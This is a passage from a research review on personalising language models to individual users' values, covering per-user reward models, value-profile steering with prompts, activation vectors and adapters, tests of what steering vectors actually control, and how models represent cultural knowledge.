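Later methods are designed to learn more from a few choices. Lee and colleagues object that LoRe gives each user a single set of weights even when the user's choices are few or inconsistent. Their method represents each user as a bell curve, which is narrow for someone who always prefers the same style and wide for someone whose choices vary. During training, it gives less influence to uncertain estimates. They report that it beats both LoRe and VPL on the three datasets in the table. *PerSPL* instead adds data by predicting labels for a user's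 responses that came without a comparison.

These tests still include few real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) uses PersonalLLM and the two- and four-type datasets from the VPL study, and describes all three as widely used.

### When other people's choices help

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) studied respect, which people would more readily call a value. Twenty-one people at their university viewed scenes from a simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. They judged whether one agent was behaving respectfully as it moved around picking apples and collecting garbage.

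People meant quite different things by "respectfully". The researchers identified 12 criteria that participants used, such as staying in one's own orchard, not taking others' apples, and entering a neighbour's orchard only if the neighbour had done it first. One participant used a single criterion and three used seven. Only two participants used the same set.

All participants labelled the same 50 scenes as respectful or disrespectful. The researchers trained a small neural network for each participant on 30 of that person's labels, and a collective network on all 630 labels. The individual networks averaged 59% balanced accuracy on the remaining scenes, and the collective network scored 48%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing gives 50%.

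In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Here the individual networks were right 79% of the time and the collective one 77%. Participants also agreed more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.460, compared with 0.336 in the first study. (A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more than by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.)

Blair and colleagues take the contrast to mean that people's differences over respect are real and that more data would not average them out. The individual networks' better performance supports the first claim, but the collective network's failure is weak evidence for the second. Its 630 labels came from the same 50 scenes, so it was trained on many people's opinions of each scene but on hardly more scenes than the individual networks were.

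Disagreement between participants also cannot, by itself, explain a score no better than chance. If participants called roughly the same share of scenes respectful, a kappa of 0.336 implies that someone who copied another participant's labels would have a balanced accuracy of about (1 + 0.336)/2, or 67%. The paper's discussion gives the kappa as 0.23 at one point, which would make this 62%. The collective network must therefore have missed something that participants had in common.

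In the second study, the 79% and 77% came from networks that received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers describing the scenario. When the networks worked from pictures instead, the individual ones fell to 67% and the collective one stayed at 77%. Thirty choices seem to be enough to fit a network to one person when it is given the relevant features, but they are too few when it must also learn to recognise those features. Other people's choices can help with that learning. Only nine people took part, but the result is what one would expect if it is a good design to share features across people and give each person their own weights.

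In Blair and colleagues' own method, participants explained their judgments of a few scenes to a chatbot, which guessed the criterion they were using and suggested others they might consider. A language model then used the conversation to judge new scenes. In the first study, it reached 68% accuracy from four labelled scenes, compared with 59% when it saw only the participants' initial explanations. This is a large gain for a conversation that took 16 minutes on average. But copying another participant's judgments would also achieve about 68%, so the method may have captured mostly what people share. In the second study, it reached 65%, well below the networks that were given 30 choices in numerical form.

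Several participants changed their definition of respect during the conversation, sometimes because the chatbot had suggested a criterion they hadn't thought of. This is a problem for any method that assumes choices reveal fixed values. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that a person can hold many values but not think of all of them when making a given judgment, especially one that requires little deliberation. A user who quickly picks one of two answers may reveal only the first value that came to mind.

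### Values outside the shared features

Suppose Chloe also cares whether her manager hears about the mistake in private, because he would lose face in front of the team. A model whose only features are frankness and deference can't represent this. If two drafts have the same scores on both features, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, even if one goes to the manager alone and the other to the whole team. More choices from Chloe won't help, because they can change only her weights on those two features.

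The model may also infer the wrong preference from her choices. If the private drafts she has seen were usually the more deferential ones, it will infer that she strongly prefers deference. It might then recommend sending the whole team an excessively deferential message.

No set of weights in such a model can reproduce all the choices of a person with an unusual value, so the model treats her as inconsistent and some of her choices as mistakes, much as a pooled reward model treats Ben's choices as noise. Lee and colleagues' method might at least produce a wide bell curve for her, but that would only indicate that something is wrong.

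Simulations rarely reveal this problem, because researchers usually build the simulated people from the formula that the method assumes. In one test that comes closer, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people, eight for one dataset and ten for another. They learned the features from all but one of the reward models, then adapted to the remaining one using 50 choices. In most cases, the adapted model matched or clearly beat the non-adaptive one. But each reward model had learned from many people's choices, so the reward models were probably more alike than individuals are. Barreto and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage with real individuals. They may be right, but real individuals are also more likely to have values that the features miss.

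Adding more features may help, but Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with nothing in common that would transfer to new users.

Another remedy is to change how much each user's choices shape the features. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that training for the best average result neglects people with unusual preferences. Their method learns starting weights that a few choices can adjust to a new user. While learning these weights and the shared reward functions, it gives extra importance to the users whose choices it predicts worst. This should help users with unusual preferences if the training data includes people like them.

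Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, drop the assumption that everyone has the same features. They adjust the reward model's parameters for each person by the product of a shared matrix and a personal one. The features can then differ between people, but only in directions the shared matrix allows. On the Reddit summaries, this raised accuracy from the previous best of 73.25% to 74.65%. They prove that the resulting behaviour is close to optimal, except for an error that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are. A personal matrix contains more numbers than a short list of weights, so it presumably takes more choices to fit.

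### Fitting a person's similarities directly

These methods all learn from people's choices, so they capture only indirectly how someone groups things. Chong, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) instead fitted models to individuals' similarity judgments in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*. Their study is about how people perceive pictures, not about their values.

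Eight people had 45 minutes each to arrange the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together. The distances gave each person a complete similarity matrix of 4,950 pairs. The researchers then personalised DreamSim, a vision model that predicts how similar people in general will find two images. DreamSim turns each image into 1,792 numbers. The researchers left these unchanged and gave each person k a list of 1,792 weights, so that the similarity of images i and j became

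S_k(i, j) = cos(w_k ⊙ e_i, w_k ⊙ e_j).

Here e_i and e_j are the two images' lists of numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying each number by its weight. The cosine of the two resulting lists is 1 if they point in the same direction. If all the weights are 1, the formula gives DreamSim's original similarities. The fitting procedure finds weights that match the person's arrangement, with a penalty for moving away from 1. Without that penalty, so many weights could easily overfit 100 photographs.

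The earlier example of three acts shows what reweighting can do. Suppose the first feature is whether an act involves a present, and the second is whether it lets down someone the person owes something to. Refusing the gift is then (1, 1), refusing the bribe is (1, 0), and refusing overtime is (0, 1).

| Weights | Similarity, gift and bribe | Similarity, gift and overtime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.71 |
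| Presents count double | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Obligations count double | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The second row resembles Ana's way of grouping the acts, and the third resembles Chloe's. So reweighting lets a model accommodate some differences in representation, but only if it already has the relevant features. Reweighting can't turn Ana's scores into Ben's opposite ones, because each weight multiplies both items and a minus sign would cancel out. Producing Ben's scores takes a separate set of weights for valuation.

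Chong and colleagues tested the personalised models on photographs they had not used for fitting. The average correlation with a person's similarity judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314, with gains for all eight people. The models also largely reproduced which participants made similar judgments. The improvement is comparable to what Higashi found for faces. Most of the variation in each person's arrangement remains unexplained, though some of it is probably inconsistency that no model could predict.

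The researchers then used the personalised similarities to retrain models that predict each participant's brain activity. The match between these models' similarity structure and the person's judgments rose from 0.192 to 0.377, compared with 0.287 when the researchers used DreamSim's original similarities. But the models became about 9% less accurate at predicting brain activity. A small set of similarity judgments can therefore reshape a different model of the same person, and a developer would want to do roughly the same with a language model.

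Nobody seems to have tried this with moral acts yet. The moral similarity matrix that Wynn and colleagues collected describes only the average person. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) models individuals, but it predicts how each person will classify the moral content of a text, not which acts they consider alike.

The circle task might make such a study practical. A participant could plausibly arrange 50 acts and score them in a single session, which would provide the matched similarity and value judgments that Wynn and colleagues' data lack. Sentences take longer to compare than photographs, but 50 acts make only about a quarter as many pairs as Chong and colleagues obtained from each participant in 45 minutes. However, a flat circle can't show every way in which acts resemble one another.

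## Can a model be steered by a person's stated values?

A developer can ask users about their values instead of inferring them from their choices. Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire produces a value profile of 19 scores, which the user can read and correct. Getting a model to act on the profile is harder. A developer can describe the profile in the prompt, train small add-ons to the model, or use activation steering, which changes the model's representations as it generates text.

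### How activation steering works

Steering towards a value starts with pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair might answer the same request for advice, one in a way that favours achievement and the other in a way that doesn't. Researchers run the model on both texts, record its activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one list of numbers from the other. They do this for many pairs and average the differences. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, write the standard version as

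v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)],

where N is the number of pairs, x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ are the two texts in pair i, and h(x) is the list of activations for text x. The result, v, is the steering vector. Chance differences between the texts should cancel out in the average and leave only the consistent ones.

When the model later answers a question, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations at the same layer:

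h ← h + αv.

Suppose a layer had just two activations, and three pairs of texts gave the differences (1.2, 0.3), (0.9, −0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Their average is (1.0, 0.0). The second number averages to zero because the texts don't differ consistently on it. With a strength α of 0.8, steering changes activations of (0.2, 0.7) to (1.0, 0.7). Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and researchers often add them at several layers.

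The pairs can also come from a user's own writing. *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares a user's past responses with neutral ones that a model writes to the same requests. Much of what people write is boilerplate, so the method first picks out the words that the rest of the user's history makes more likely. A vector like this needs no questionnaire, but it may capture a person's style more than their values.

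### Is a value a direction?

Steering by a value profile assumes that each value corresponds to a roughly constant direction in the activations, so that the same shift promotes achievement whether the question is about a job or a family. Steering towards two values at once also assumes that adding their vectors won't make the values interfere with each other. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes such directions as "operational approximations" of complex value systems.

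*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how six moral categories are arranged inside small language models: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction separating sentences about that category from neutral sentences. He then compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

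The average cosine between the moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The models therefore distinguish the moral categories, but the directions overlap. The cosine for loyalty and authority was 0.33, so moving the activations one unit along the loyalty direction also moves them about a third of a unit along the authority direction. Some of the overlap may reflect emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences are often emotional and the study did not control for emotion.

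Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. If the model represented this dilemma as a simple combination of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane formed by the care and authority directions. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction (measured by squared length) lay in the plane of its two categories, compared with about 4% for planes of unrelated categories.

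That casts some doubt on a method that handles a dilemma by adding two value vectors. But each dilemma probe was trained on only about 16 sentence pairs in a 2,048-dimensional space, and noise in the estimated directions would make the 12% too low. A direction that detects moral content also may not change a model's advice. The results make it plausible that values have approximate directions, but not that a developer can adjust one value without affecting the others.

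### From 19 scores to two targets

Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh tested steering with real people's questionnaire answers in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They started with 959 people from a nationally representative US sample. They subtracted each person's average from that person's scores, so a positive score means that a value matters more to the person than their other values do on average. They then chose 152 profiles that were as different as possible, eight for each of the 19 values a person could score highest on. Unusual priorities are therefore much more common in this test than among ordinary users.

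Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas for the study, each a conflict between two values from different Schwartz groups. In one, someone is offered a six-month funded residency to produce a series on street vendors. Accepting would mean leaving three older neighbours who depend on them for medication and lifts, and a sister who has just had twins.

Such conflicts occur in real requests for advice, though those requests were rare in the data the researchers checked. A classifier found 92 requests for personal advice among 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot, and 23 of the 92 contained a conflict between values.

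For each dilemma, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this rating by the user's score for the value and steers towards the two values with the highest products. The study applied it to the residency dilemma for a user who strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and resources. These invented numbers show how the selection could work:

| Value | User's priority | Relevance | Product |
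|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Resources | +1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Self-direction in action | +1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Dependability | +0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Caring | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Societal security | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Tradition | −1.5 | 0 | 0.0 |

The method picks achievement and self-direction, as it did in the study. Resources matter slightly more to this user than self-direction but are less relevant to the decision. Without personalisation, or with only the user's demographics, the model advised staying at home. Every version that used the user's values favoured the residency.

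Taken literally, the formula gives every irrelevant value a score of 0, which is higher than the score of any relevant value that the user ranks below average. If a dilemma involved only values that the user cares little about, the method would therefore steer the model towards irrelevant ones.

A more basic limitation is that everybody gets the same relevance ratings. This suits Ana and Ben, who see the same considerations in an act but weigh them differently. But Chloe sees refusing an elder's gift as failing an obligation, while Ana sees it as avoiding a debt. If the classifier rates the gift as Ana would, it will leave out the value that matters most to Chloe, and no priority score can correct for that. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation may raise different values for different people, and suggest personalising relevance as well.

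### Prompts, steering and adapters compared

The study compared several ways of giving the model this information:

- The demographic prompt stated the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity.
- The full-profile prompt sorted all 19 values into five bands, from "strongly prioritize" to "much lower priority".
- The targeted prompt named the two selected values. It also named up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average, and told the model to put the selected values first.
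- Steering added the vectors for the two selected values at six layers each, in the middle and later part of the model. The researchers built each vector from about 137 pairs of short answers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of the differences, rather than a plain average.
- Adapters are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The researchers trained one adapter per value with direct preference optimization, the method for favouring preferred answers that came up earlier.

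They tested each method on 132 new dilemmas with all 152 profiles, which gave 20,064 responses per method on the main model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The alignment score is the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. GPT-4o rated each response's logic from 1 to 5.

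| Method | Alignment, Llama | Alignment, Qwen3 8B | Alignment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logic, Llama | Logic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Demographic prompt | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| Full-profile prompt | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 3.64 | 2.90 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 | 3.81 | 3.49 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 0.343 | – | 3.46 | 3.24 |
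| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 0.543 | – | 3.16 | 2.74 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 0.249 | – | 3.70 | 3.98 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 0.593 | – | 3.41 | 3.30 |

Demographic information was nearly useless. This fits the earlier evidence that group membership explains only a small part of the variation in people's values, though the models may also have used the information poorly.

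The targeted prompt beat the full profile on all three models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to choosing the relevant values and contrasting them with less important ones. Much of the benefit seems to come from the contrast, which may matter more than the choice of values. When they removed the lower-priority values from the targeted prompt, its alignment on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as the full profile's 0.292. The comparison is rough because this check used half as many responses. The full-profile prompt also lists the user's low priorities, but it doesn't tell the model to put one relevant value ahead of another.

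The case for changing activations is weaker than the Llama results suggest. On Llama, adding steering to the targeted prompt raised alignment by 0.106 but lowered logic by 0.65 points. On Qwen, it raised alignment by just 0.002 and lowered logic by 0.74. The researchers tuned steering less carefully for Qwen, which may explain part of the difference. They also suggest that steering has less to add on Qwen because Qwen follows explicit instructions better. If they are right, steering may add little to today's much larger models. Adapters helped on both models, but less on Qwen (0.05, compared with 0.15 on Llama).

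### Why self-enhancement came out lowest

Users who most value power, wealth or success got the worst-aligned advice. This table gives Llama's alignment scores for some of the groups, with eight people in each:

| User's highest value | No personalisation | Full-profile prompt | Targeted prompt | Adapters and targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Resources | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
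| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer towards, and suspect this is because the model is cautious and prosocial by default. The defaults clearly matter, since without personalisation the model's advice put priorities in slightly the wrong order for people who put dominance or resources first.

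But the researchers' description "hardest to steer" is misleading for the dominance and resources groups, which finished lower because they started lower. With adapters and a targeted prompt, alignment rose by 0.45 for dominance and 0.52 for resources, compared with 0.37 for both caring and nature. The description fits achievement better, which gained only 0.32. The full-profile prompt raised alignment by only 0.08 for the dominance group, compared with 0.18 for caring, apparently because a general description of the user was too weak to overcome the model's defaults.

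Logic scores were also lower for these values. When both targets were personal values, such as achievement and self-direction, steering with a targeted prompt averaged only 2.78 out of 5. The researchers think the judge was partly penalising the values themselves, despite instructions not to. Pushing a model away from its usual advice could also make its reasoning worse.

To check the judge, the researchers asked 52 people to rate 299 responses for logic. People gave responses from adapters with a targeted prompt an average of 3.88, compared with the judge's 3.41, so the judge seems to have scored these responses too low. The sample contained no responses from activation steering, which had the lowest logic score on both models when combined with a targeted prompt. It therefore remains unclear whether steering damages a model's reasoning.

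### What the automated ratings leave untested

In a second check, 51 people rated how strongly responses expressed particular values, without considering whether they agreed. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of the selected values only from 4.44 to 4.62 on the six-point scale, although it had nearly tripled the automated alignment score. A user might barely notice the difference. The alignment score could rise much more because it is a correlation that depends on the order of the values, which small shifts can change. People's ratings correlated moderately with the automated ones (0.48). The check didn't include steering or adapters, which might have produced a more visible effect.

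Model judges are also unreliable when they rate values directly. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to rate, from −10 to 10, how strongly texts support or oppose a value. In 48% of cases, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value. Asking them to rank texts against one another instead reduced this to 29%. Poole and Jahanbakhsh relied on one judge's direct ratings, but because the same judge rated every method, the comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

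The researchers chose not to ask the owners of the 152 profiles whether the advice reflected their values, because people's opinions of a response also depend on its other qualities. They also weren't trying to predict what users would decide. The study therefore shows that a model can give advice that matches a questionnaire, but Yao and colleagues found that questionnaire scores barely predict people's priorities in concrete cases. A model could match someone's profile perfectly and still misjudge what they would prioritize in the situation they asked about.

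### Other ways to choose values and set their strength

VISPA, the method from Zheng and colleagues, chooses values without using information about the user. It picks the six values most relevant to the question from a pool of 31, which includes Schwartz's ten basic values, Confucianism, karma and honour. It then generates a separate steered response for each value, because the researchers found that combining several vectors in one response diluted the values and made the model unstable. Depending on which aim of pluralistic alignment the developer has chosen, another model summarises the six responses, picks one, or turns them into a distribution of answers.

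VISPA also adjusts the steering strength for each input, using a probe to estimate whether the value is already present and making only as large a change as needed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same strength every time. On a general benchmark, VISPA came closer to the distribution of human answers than a persona-based method did (a distance of 0.25, compared with 0.38). It did no better at following a specified value (37.3% accuracy, compared with 37.7%), which is the task most like serving one person.

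VALUEFLOW tries to control how strongly a model expresses a value, with targets from −2 (strongly reject) to +2 (strongly value). Kim and colleagues set these targets mainly through prompts and tested 32 values on ten models. Some values, such as hedonism, were easy to increase but hard to decrease, and conformity hardly moved in either direction. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their usual level of benevolence even when the target was −2, and in one example Claude declined to play someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them.

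When the researchers set five values at once, the one with a target of +2 dominated. Negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. A model given a user's 19 graded scores would therefore probably express the highest value at the expense of the others. They also tested steering through activations and embeddings, which gave only limited control.

### Keeping the vector and changing the labels

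A steering vector may also capture something other than the value it is named after. Gao and colleagues showed this with NormBank, a dataset of social norms that depend on context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They gave a model both situations, each followed by the same question and the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected). They recorded the activations just before the model answered and built a vector from the differences.

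This vector might represent social approval or just the model being about to write "C" rather than "A". To find out which, the researchers kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters meant. If A now means "expected" and C means "normal", a vector for approval should make the model favour A, while a vector for the letter will still make it favour C.

The table gives the average results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The numbers are changes in the log odds of the target answer over the contrasting answer. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, and a change of 4.63 by about 100.

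| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original labels, steering appears to work very well. After every relabelling, the effect depended more on the letter than on the meaning. When all three meanings moved to new letters, steering pushed the models slightly away from the intended meaning. It clearly pushed them toward the intended meaning only in some of the cases where one meaning kept its letter.

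The researchers traced the problem to recording the activations just before the answer. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. When they instead recorded the activations at the end of the situation, before the model had seen the question or the options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. But the effect on meaning remained close to zero, so removing most of the letter effect did not produce a working vector for approval.

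On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset in which people label actions as bad, OK or good, the average effect instead followed the meaning more than the letter in all five relabellings. Steering changed the probability of the target answer relative to its alternative by 0.067 to 0.196 when the researchers tracked the meaning, and by −0.023 to 0.102 when they tracked the letter. The reason for the contrast with NormBank is unknown, because the researchers also used different layers, a different strength, and pairs of different actions rather than the same action in two contexts. The result also depends on the model, since the effect in Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more even on NormBank once the researchers also varied the order of the options and the symbols used for them.

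One remedy is to build vectors under all six labellings and average them to cancel out the effect of the letters. With these averaged vectors, three of the four models followed meaning more than letter on NormBank, but Mistral still followed the letter slightly more.

Multiple-choice results can also be a poor guide to what a model writes in free text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. The vector for refusing requests strongly raised the models' preference for refusal in multiple-choice questions but did not make them refuse more often in free text. The vector for sycophancy did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it made the models' free-text answers more sycophantic by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale.

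These findings weaken claims that a vector controls a value if researchers built the vector from multiple-choice questions and tested it with the same answer letters. This is an obvious risk with survey questions, because a model that seems to move towards a group's answers may only have come to prefer the letter "C". The findings don't affect value prompts, and they are less of a problem for Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who built their vectors from advice without answer letters and scored free text.

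The paired answers used to build the vector could still differ in more than values. If answers favouring achievement also tend to sound more decisive, the vector will make advice more decisive, and a judge might mistake that for a greater emphasis on achievement. Averaging doesn't remove a difference that appears in most of the pairs. Researchers could check for this by building a vector from answers in one style and testing whether it still promotes the value in answers written in another style.

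## How do models represent different cultures internally?

Steering can only bring out what a model already encodes, which for a culture could include facts, values, and a tendency to act on those values. Suppose Chloe lives in a country where elders hand out money at New Year. A model might encode this fact. It might also encode that most people there think it disrespectful to refuse an elder's gift, and it might give that value weight when Chloe asks for advice. A model could easily encode the fact without encoding the value or acting on it, and most research on models' internals has tested only facts.

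### Naming a culture or only implying it

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "green" only if the question mentions Japan, and "orange" otherwise. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this gap between the cultural knowledge a model has and the knowledge it uses when only the language of the question implies the culture.

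One study tested seven models on questions with two possible answers, usually one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Some questions asked for the user's most likely name or city, and others were about food, traditions or laws. Each question came in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The success rate was usually more than 10 percentage points higher in English with the country named than in the local language without it. This gap reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, for example 22 points for Gemma 2 27B compared with 35 for Gemma 2 9B.

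This comparison changes both the language and the mention of the country, so weak Bengali skills could account for part of the 68 points. But adding a single local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap for every model. The models could evidently read the languages well enough to use a clearer hint about the country.

The researchers also tried steering Gemma 2 9B with vectors built from the difference between prompts that name a country and the same prompts without the country. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the country, where guessing would give 0.5.

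| Country | Only implied | Steered with its own vector | Steered with the other countries' average vector | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| France | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Russia | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Turkey | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Gemma got only 60% of the plain English questions about the United States right, which suggests that it didn't assume every user was American. It seems either to have inferred little about where the user was or to have often picked an answer by its position in the list, which would also pull every score towards 0.5. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when no country was named, which is sensible for a question like "In which city do I most likely live?"

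The average of the vectors from four countries also helped with a fifth, so the vectors seem to partly encode an instruction to answer for the user's own country, whichever it is. The average vector raised the American score, whereas a vector that just meant "choose the answer that isn't American" should have lowered it.

Naming the country worked best on these questions, but in free writing it made stories and recipes more alike, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated them more stereotypical. Steered texts were more varied than those written with the country named, and less stereotypical in every language except French. Veselovsky and colleagues didn't ask people from these countries what they thought of the texts.

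To find where the model localises its answers, the team used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another. If the answer changes, the copied activations must carry the relevant information. To test an implied culture, they copied activations from a prompt in the local language into its plain English version. To test a named culture, they copied activations from a local-language prompt that named the country into the same prompt without the name. In both cases the local answer became most likely at around layers 23 to 30 of Gemma 2 9B, though the effect was weaker when the language only implied the country. The model therefore seems to use much the same mechanism for named and implied cultures.

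### Recognising a name or producing it

A question with two options tests whether a model recognises the right answer. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested whether models can also produce it. They took 27 roles from an index of folk tales, such as the supreme sky god, and found who fills each role in ten mythologies, from Greek and Norse to Finnish and Mesopotamian. This gave 270 names, which they used to test 18 open models in three ways:

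- A linear probe read the activations for a sentence such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and had to tell which of the ten cultures the name came from.
- In a multiple-choice test, the model picked the right name from the ten that fill the same role in different cultures.
- In free generation, the model had to name, say, the supreme sky god in Finnish mythology without any options.

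| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Average of 18 models | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the culture but the model gave a wrong name. This happened for 65% of names on average, while both failed for 18%. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the cultures distinctly and lose the distinction when they turn activations into words. Patching supports part of this, since swapping activations between cultures changed the name the model favoured mainly when the swap was made in the last quarter of the layers.

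The conclusion may be too strong, because only the first two tests supply the name. A person may know that Ukko sounds Finnish and still be unable to name the Finnish sky god. Weak memory can explain that failure without anything suppressing the answer. A classifier that saw only the letters of each name was right 60% of the time, so part of the probe's 79% accuracy may come from spelling and have little to do with culture.

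Some of the failures may also come from the answer key. It lists Thor as the Norse sky god, although the researchers note that the chief sky god is Odin. A model that answers "Odin" is marked wrong, but in the multiple-choice test it would pick Thor, the only Norse name among the options. Wrong answers were often plausible figures from the right mythology, as one would expect if the questions were ambiguous.

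The language of the question mattered here too. English worked better for Greek and Egyptian mythology (by 24 and 18 percentage points), while the local language worked slightly better for Chinese and Finnish. The researchers suggest this is because most writing about each mythology is in the language that worked better. Counting a name as known if the model produced it in either language raised the success rate by 8 points, and extra English rewordings did not account for the gain. So a model's failure to name a god in one language is poor evidence that it doesn't know the name.

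### Do dominant cultures absorb others?

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, reach a less favourable view of the model's internal representations. Their method, CultureScope, starts with a question such as where people in Greece like to go on holiday. The model might answer "Zakynthos". The researchers insert the activations behind that answer into a second prompt, which asks the model to list the cultural knowledge in those activations. They then discard items unrelated to the question. Repeating this for many questions produces a list of concepts for each country.

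The cultural flattening score from country A to country B is the share of A's list that also appears in B's, leaving out concepts found in every country's list. Concepts count for more if they come up often and relate closely to the questions. Suppose all concepts count equally, A's list has four, and three of them are also among the 30 on B's list. The score from A to B is 3/4, or 0.75, but from B to A it is only 3/30, or 0.1. Yu and colleagues would take this difference as a sign that the model represents A through B.

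In a comparison of 14 countries across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, countries in the same region tended to overlap in both directions. Iran, the United States and China often absorbed other countries, and the researchers infer that models may have learned to represent Ethiopia and Algeria through Iran and the United States.

The score doesn't fully support that inference. As the example shows, a country with a long list will seem to absorb countries with short ones, even if the model represents them separately. Neighbouring countries also share foods, games and holidays. The test questions come with reference answers for each country, so one could check whether the model's lists overlap more than the reference answers do. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether the model has merged the countries or accurately represented what they share.

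In a separate test, the models answered multiple-choice questions in which one wrong option was correct for a neighbouring country and two were correct for countries elsewhere. The study grouped countries by how much text exists in their main language, which is a crude measure for a country like Algeria that shares its language with many others. For countries in the middle group, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the neighbour's answer 21% of the time, compared with 16% for each of the other wrong options. For countries with the least text, the figures were 19% for the neighbour's answer and 21% for each of the others, so the preference for the neighbour's answer had disappeared. It also disappeared in Aya, but shrank only slightly in Qwen.

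The models appear less biased here, but they also got fewer of these questions right (37% compared with 45% for Llama). A model can only confuse a country with its neighbour if it has some information about both. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are less biased about these cultures because they hardly represent them, and that adding training data for such cultures should come before removing bias.

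Chelombitko and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, since they think more training text would mostly strengthen representations that already work. They note that both problems can exist in one model. The difference may also come from the cultures they chose. The ten mythologies they studied all have a substantial written record, and they left out sub-Saharan African, Native American and Polynesian traditions, for which a lack of knowledge seems more likely.

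Both studies tested factual knowledge. A model that can distinguish Ukko from Zeus, or a Greek holiday from a Turkish one, may still have no representation of how people in those countries weigh duty against freedom.

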